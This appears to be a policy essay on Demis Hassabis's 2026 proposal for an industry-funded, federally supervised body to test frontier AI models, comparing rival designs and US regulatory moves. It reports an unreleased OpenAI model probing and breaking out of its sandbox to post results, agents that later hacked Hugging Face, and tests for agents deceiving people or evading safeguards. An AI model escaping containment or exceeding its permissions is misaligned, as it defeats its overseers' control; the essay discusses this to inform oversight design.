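The labs may also need a government's permission to cooperate. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers sued the companies six days after the September statements, arguing that a coordinated slowdown would break antitrust law and make subscriptions worth less. Amodei had already asked for a narrow waiver for safety discussions, while Altman thought the labs could begin without one. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. This legal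 obstacle is a stronger reason for government involvement than the one Hassabis gave at Stanford.

### A CERN for AI

Hassabis told Levin that, ideally, scientists would have built AGI in a research facility, "perhaps like a CERN". CERN is the physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in 1954 to share the cost of particle accelerators. He said the best researchers would have criticised each other's ideas and tried to understand each step before taking the next. AGI might have come ten years later, but the public could have had some of the benefits before then, because the facility could have split off specialised systems such as AlphaFold to work on diseases.

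In Armstrong and colleagues' model, merging teams usually lowers the risk, which supports him. With the values used above, a single team has no competitors and chooses complete safety. But the model doesn't allow new teams to form, and a joint project would have had trouble preventing them from forming.

Suppose the careful project needed 30 years from 2010 and a hurried one needed 20, figures that roughly fit Hassabis's dates. By 2025 the careful project would be half finished. A group that left with everything it had learned would need only ten more years at the faster pace and would reach AGI in 2035, five years before its former colleagues. On these assumptions, leaving would be tempting in any year until the project finished.

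Physicists who leave CERN can't easily build another 27-kilometre collider, and they couldn't sell its results if they did. AI researchers in 2010 needed little more than ordinary computers, and DeepMind began with a couple of million dollars. According to Hassabis, the success of transformers at language then turned AI into a product that companies could improve with engineering and money. A facility that published its work, as CERN does, would have shown everyone its methods. Keeping them secret might have protected them for a while, but it would have made open criticism much harder.

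His specialised systems would have helped by making patience more rewarding. If they raised the payoff for mutual care from 3 to 3.5, the risk needed to make it stable would fall from 25% to 12.5%. But they would not have made up for all the harm of waiting. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and a ten-year delay to AGI could mean many deaths like that.

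The plan would probably have failed once language models started to make money. A joint project would be easier to police today, because frontier models need huge data centres that are hard to hide. But companies and countries would also give up far more by joining.

### Light, fast and informed by the labs

At Stanford, Hassabis said "smart regulation" should be light, adapt quickly, and draw on what the leading labs are seeing. He did not propose a particular institution.

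His case for speed is strong. He said any rule made two years ago would already be "ancient history", and that leading scientists couldn't agree even now on a short list of necessary checks. A rule that covered only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, for example, would miss dangerous models once developers learned to train them with less. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

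But a law can set a general duty without naming a technology or a number. In 1916 a New York court held that the carmaker Buick owed a duty of care to a driver whose wooden wheel had collapsed, even though he had bought the car from a dealer. The same principle works for cars full of software. Lawmakers could require AI companies to take reasonable care, report serious incidents and pay for the harm they cause. They could leave the technical details to people who can update them.

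Liability can also change the payoffs. Suppose rushing carries a 10% risk of an accident that harms the public but costs the lab nothing. In the first table, damages of 12 would reduce the lab's expected payoff from rushing alone from 4 to 2.8, so care would be the better choice. But a company can't pay more than it has. If it went bankrupt after paying 4, rushing alone would still be worth 3.6, so for the worst accidents, someone has to check for danger beforehand.

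That makes "light" the most doubtful of his conditions. He reasonably wants to avoid blocking useful work, such as cures for diseases. But if rushing gives a lab an advantage, a rule that doesn't reduce that advantage will not change its behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which unsafe teams may be caught and earn nothing. In the first table, that penalty would make mutual care stable if inspectors caught a rushing lab more than a quarter of the time. The rules could be few and simple, but they would need serious inspections and penalties.

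The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September was very light. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Audits could help labs trust each other, but with no penalty for breaking it, the accord does little to restrain a lab that has decided to rush.

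Hassabis is right that regulators need the labs' knowledge, since the labs see new abilities months before anyone else. But the labs also have an interest in rules that suit them. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

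Sacks's test is unfair if the labs are in either of the games above, because a lab that slows down alone can lose even if it is sincere. Still, a regulator shouldn't have to guess at anyone's motives. It could require labs to hand over their data and have independent experts interpret it, which would give it the labs' knowledge without relying on their advice. The Stanford Daily reports that Hassabis supports independent evaluations, which would be a start. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can do this, though Anthropic decided how much of the evidence METR could publish.

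### The public's concern

Hassabis told Levin that "the public's right to be concerned" about AI, because people can use it for harm and because it will disrupt society even if it works well.

In June 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Concern was lower in most of the 25 countries Pew surveyed that year. The median was 34%, and the figure in South Korea was 16%. These surveys predate the security incidents of summer 2026, but Hendrix reviewed more recent polls and found that most Americans think AI is moving too fast.

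Many Americans also seem to accept the trade-off Hassabis proposes. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred speed. The survey didn't mention the downsides of delay, which made safety easier to favour, so the true margin may be smaller. Hardly anyone at the time named technology as the country's top problem, so few people considered the issue urgent. By September 2026, according to Berkowitz, members of Congress had realised that they could win votes by cracking down on AI.

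Hassabis thinks the industry can improve its reputation by producing clear benefits, and said there should be "20 AlphaFolds". Curing a common cancer would change some minds, but a new medicine would not address privacy, state control, the size of technology companies or jobs, which Levin had listed as likely reasons for the public's mood.

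## The standards body he proposed in July 2026

At Stanford, Hassabis described the kind of regulation he wanted without naming an institution, and told Levin he would probably say more later in the year. On 14 July, less than eight weeks after the talk, he published an essay asking the United States to set up a standards body that would test frontier models before release, funded by the industry and supervised by the federal government. He probably had much of the plan in mind at Stanford already, because he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials before he published it, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

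### What Washington had already done

The US government was already getting early access to some models. On 5 May, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced voluntary agreements with several developers, according to the accounting firm EY. At the start of June, President Trump signed an executive order that made early access a general policy. An earlier draft, which Politico published on 22 May, the day Hassabis spoke at Stanford, had given the government 90 days with each model. Trump delayed signing after the industry objected, and the final order cut the period to 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The scheme was voluntary, but the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) still advised companies to consider allowing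 for the 30 days in their release schedules.

Less than two weeks later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos's ability to find and exploit software weaknesses had alarmed officials. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Anthropic switched the models off, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. It then negotiated for two and a half weeks, with no established procedure to follow, and restored them on 1 July. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Both companies called the government's demands excessive.

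Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call". The executive order had already introduced the voluntary 30-day review that his essay described. He wanted a specialist body with known rules to run the review, and wanted passing it to become compulsory later.

### How the body would work

The body would first choose a set of benchmarks and a minimum score on them. Any model above that score would count as "Frontier-class", whether American or foreign, and whether or not people could download it. Models below that score, including most from startups and universities, would be exempt. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, instead sets its threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training. Hassabis's approach has the advantage of measuring a model's capabilities, which are what make it dangerous.

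Scores depend on how testers run a model, though. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with different software around it, so the body would have to specify the software as well as the questions.

Hassabis also wants the body to update the benchmarks as AI improves. But if the line rises with the best models, a new model as capable as last year's best will fall below it and escape testing, even though it is just as dangerous. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, today's cyber capabilities and much worse biological and nuclear ones could be available in open-source models that no government could control. Open models usually trail the frontier by some months, so a rising line might exempt the models he was worried about. The body could prevent this by also setting a fixed line for dangerous abilities.

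In the first phase, labs would volunteer their models for review "up to 30 days before release". The essay makes 30 days the maximum, so a lab that handed over its model a week before launch would comply. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes 30 days as the minimum instead.

The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other serious dangers, and the body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories where national security was involved. It would also check whether agents try to deceive people or get around their safeguards. Kahn reports a case that shows why agents need their own tests. An unreleased OpenAI model received conflicting instructions about where to post the results of an experiment, including one to post them on GitHub. OpenAI was running the model in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the open internet. The model spent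 an hour looking for weaknesses in the sandbox, broke out and posted the results. OpenAI concluded that monitors have to follow a whole task, because each step can look harmless on its own.

The labs would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, because a lab that knows the questions can train its model to answer them without making it any safer. Hassabis suggested updating the tests every quarter at first. That is reasonable, because if the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR found, it grows by nearly 80% in a quarter.

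Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) connects the slowdown idea to "Plan A", a proposal by some influential AI researchers for countries to delay superintelligence together. Hassabis did not specify what would trigger a slowdown or who would order it.

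A slowdown run by a supervised body might survive an antitrust suit like the one subscribers filed against the labs in September. In 1975 the Supreme Court allowed New York Stock Exchange members to fix their commissions together, which would normally have been illegal, because Congress had assigned a federal agency to supervise those rates. A slowdown would probably need similar backing from Congress.

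### One model's path to release

Suppose a lab plans to release a model on 1 June. In April it runs the body's public benchmarks and finds that the model scores above the threshold. On 2 May it gives the testers access to the model and a draft model card, which describes how the model works and what its developers know about its risks.

In the first week, the testers put the model in a copy of a company's computer network and see whether it can break into the main server without help. At a National Laboratory, biologists with security clearance check whether it helps a beginner plan work with a dangerous virus. Other testers give it long office tasks and leave a locked file of answers within reach.

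If the model breaks into the file once in every 1,000 attempts, the testers would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen even once, since 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. Running a long task that many times takes a lot of computing power, which is one reason Hassabis wants the body to have substantial funding. If the testers missed the behaviour and customers then gave the model a million such tasks a day, it would break in about 1,000 times daily.

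On 17 May the biologists discover that the model will answer a dangerous question if someone splits it into harmless-looking parts. The lab trains the model to refuse. The testers repeat that test and many of the others, because the new training could have changed its other behavior.

During the voluntary phase, the lab can release the model on 1 June whatever the testers have found, though doing so would do some damage to its reputation. In the compulsory phase, it has to wait until the model passes. If a user finds another trick in July, the lab and the body work on a fix together. They can fix the model if the lab runs it on its own computers, but no fix can reach every copy of a model that people have downloaded.

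Hassabis did not say what would count as a pass or how a lab could appeal against a refusal.

### FINRA, the model for the body

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. More than 3,000 firms belong to it, and their fees pay for most of its work. It can fine or expel member firms. The law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to be a member, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business.

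Brokers fund FINRA, but it answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees financial markets. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, inspects it and hears appeals against its penalties.

In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled, in a preliminary decision, that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage called Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the case. A private body that could keep an AI model off the US market would probably also need a government agency to review its refusals quickly enough for labs to keep to a 30-day schedule.

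It isn't obvious which agency that would be. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees a self-regulatory organisation for futures trading, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees the body that sets reliability standards for the power grid, so Kahn is not quite right that only the SEC has explicit legal authority to oversee such organisations. In each case, Congress passed a law for one particular industry. The president can invite AI companies to volunteer, but a compulsory test would almost certainly need a new law.

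There are also far fewer frontier AI labs than brokerages. No brokerage can threaten FINRA by refusing to pay, because thousands of others would still have to. If six frontier labs split the cost of Hassabis's proposed standards body equally, each would provide about 17% of its budget, and any of them could leave during the voluntary phase.

### The rival designs

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had published their own plans in the weeks before the essay, and Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compares the plans. All three men want independent tests before release and want the United States to set the terms. They disagree mainly about who should have the final say.

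| | Existing institution | Who would be in charge | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | FINRA | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Voluntary reviews, then a compulsory pass for the US market |
| Amodei | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A federal agency | Could block a release from the first day |
| Altman | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | A US-led international forum | Certifies countries and companies, and can limit access to models and markets |

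The FAA does not let an airliner carry passengers until it has approved the design. A similar agency for AI would remove the biggest weakness in Hassabis's first phase, which is that labs are free to ignore the results. But Congress would have to create the agency, which would then have to use untried tests to block models. Hassabis's body could begin sooner and find out which tests work before they were used to block anything.

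A government agency can also rely too much on the companies it regulates. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two crashes then killed 346 people. Few outsiders understood the aircraft as well as Boeing did, and frontier labs have the same advantage with their AI models.

Altman's plan deals with other countries more directly, but the IAEA is an awkward template for AI. Its inspectors track nuclear material, which is hard to make and hard to hide, whereas anyone who has an AI model's files can copy them. The threat of losing access to American models would also mean little to China. In the week of Hassabis's essay, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models.

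### Who supported the plan

The proposal quickly drew praise, including from rivals. Altman and Elon Musk both called it "thoughtful", and Musk added that it was "certainly a good starting point for discussions". According to The Information, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called it "important". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". Mustafa Suleyman, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and now runs Microsoft AI, also backed it.

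The most surprising supporter was David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who has generally opposed regulating technology. He saw merit in the idea and preferred it to direct government regulation. Many of the other supporters may have made a similar comparison. Anthropic had lost two models overnight a month earlier, and a lab would have preferred almost any written procedure to that. Supporting the proposal did not commit anyone to submit a model.

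### The objections

FINRA's critics think it is too soft on the firms that fund it. Kahn quotes Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, as saying that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to follow the rules. FINRA can also label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", but it labeled none in the first year, when SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that should have qualified. SLCG is not neutral, since it works for law firms that bring securities cases, but FINRA's failure to use the label at all is still hard to dismiss.

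Fines would be even less of a deterrent in AI. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had annualised revenue averaging about $50 billion each, and a company of that size takes in enough to cover a $10 million fine in less than two hours. Hassabis's compulsory phase would not have this weakness, because refusing to let a lab sell its model is a far stronger penalty. But he only wants to "encourage" labs to protect their systems from hackers and vet their key staff, and FINRA's record suggests that encouragement will not be enough.

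Three policy researchers, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare the plan's funding to that of the credit-rating agencies, which took money from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 crisis. Hassabis's answer, he told Axios, is a board with a majority of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Most of FINRA's board members also come from outside the industry, but the researchers warn that such members can acquire conflicts of interest over time.

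They suggest that AI companies should pay for shared testing equipment but not for the work of deciding what counts as safe. This is a good compromise because equipment is the expensive part, and a biased funder could do the most damage by influencing what counts as a pass. Industry money doesn't have to ruin a regulator. The Food and Drug Administration gets nearly half its budget from fees paid by the companies it regulates, though Congress sets the terms.

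Independent experts will be hard to find, because most people who understand frontier models have worked for a frontier lab. The Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic. The replacement resigned in July after about three months. This instability is a reason to keep the testers at some distance from the government as well as the labs.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now leads the safety organisation LawZero, objected that the plan is voluntary. He understood the practical reasons for this but told Kahn that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory system. The essay does describe a compulsory stage, but it does not set a date for that stage or say who decides that the tests have proved effective. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* had made a similar point in June, arguing that "the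 world needs more than voluntary commitments".

The power grid is a useful precedent for how voluntary standards can become compulsory. American utilities founded a reliability council in 1968, after a huge blackout in the Northeast, and for decades its standards were voluntary. After another blackout cut off about 50 million people in 2003, Congress passed a law, and the standards became binding in 2007, almost 40 years after the council was founded. If Hassabis is right that AGI could arrive around 2030, the labs may have only about four years from his July 2026 proposal.

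Another gap, Kahn points out, is that a government that builds a model for its army has no need to sell it in the United States, so it can ignore the test. The essay's only answer is a hope that the American body will lead to shared international standards. Amodei's agency would have the same limitation, and so would Altman's forum, at least for a country that can build powerful models itself.

The gap is wider than this because the labs also use models long before they release them. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke out in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, so a review in the 30 days before release would have come too late. Ma (2026) reports in *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system* that Amodei promised in September to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. Hassabis endorsed Amodei's wider plan for slowing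 down, and evaluators with this access would fill the largest gap in Hassabis's own proposal.

### What has happened since July

Hassabis wanted the body to be running "before year-end". For a few weeks this looked possible. On 17 July Bloomberg reported that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, but Trump had not yet seen it.

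The government then chose a looser arrangement. In early August it met the main AI companies and agreed a voluntary testing framework, which it did not publish, Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Officials also circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but it had stalled by the end of the month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

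In September, when the heads of the labs called for a slower pace, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Bessent said that the labs "can slow down any time they want to" and that the government would not take responsibility for their products (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, took Trump's comment as a reason to prefer independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, drew nearly the opposite lesson from banking, that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. FINRA's structure suggests that both are partly right, since FINRA writes detailed rules but a public agency can overrule it.

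After six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September, Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the SEC. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, so Hassabis's idea could still be adopted.

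The standards body will almost certainly miss Hassabis's deadline. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, which run out on 12 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force ordered a report on the risks of AI and planned a system for labs to report incidents, but did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. As of early December, no body of the kind Hassabis proposed appears to exist.

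Members of Congress have proposed going further than the accord. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, so they are closer to Amodei's plan than to Hassabis's.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model, but it would not set binding federal safety standards for labs to follow.
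- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models cause to others unintentionally. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most about models that labs have not released, and its speed limit would make the slowdown Hassabis suggested compulsory. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in spring 2027, they would start in autumn 2028, at the beginning of the range Hassabis gave in October for AGI's arrival. None of the three is law, and each would need Trump's signature.

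### "Worse than no regulation"

In October, Hassabis sounded more cautious about new laws. According to a Chinese-language report by 澎湃新闻, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that rushing to legislate before people understand a technology well almost inevitably produces the wrong regulation, and that wrong regulation is worse than none.

This is consistent with the design in his essay, where he also wanted to try out the tests before putting them into law. The body could replace a bad test within months, whereas Congress can take years to correct a bad law.

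The remark is too strong as a general rule, though. At Stanford he argued that competition pushes labs to neglect safety, so having no regulation is dangerous too. A clumsy rule that delayed every release by a month would do some harm, but probably less than a catastrophe. The remark is more convincing when applied to a test that passes dangerous models, because people would trust those models more than if nobody had tested them.

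The conflict is over timing. In July, Hassabis wanted the body to start work within months and wrote that compulsory testing "could quickly follow". But it could be delayed for a very long time if legislation has to wait until people understand AI well. He said at Stanford that leading scientists could not agree even on a short list of necessary checks, and in October he expected AGI within two to three years. On that schedule, compulsory testing might not begin until after AGI arrives. Hassabis could resolve the conflict by giving Bengio the roadmap he requested, with a date or a set of results that would end the voluntary stage.
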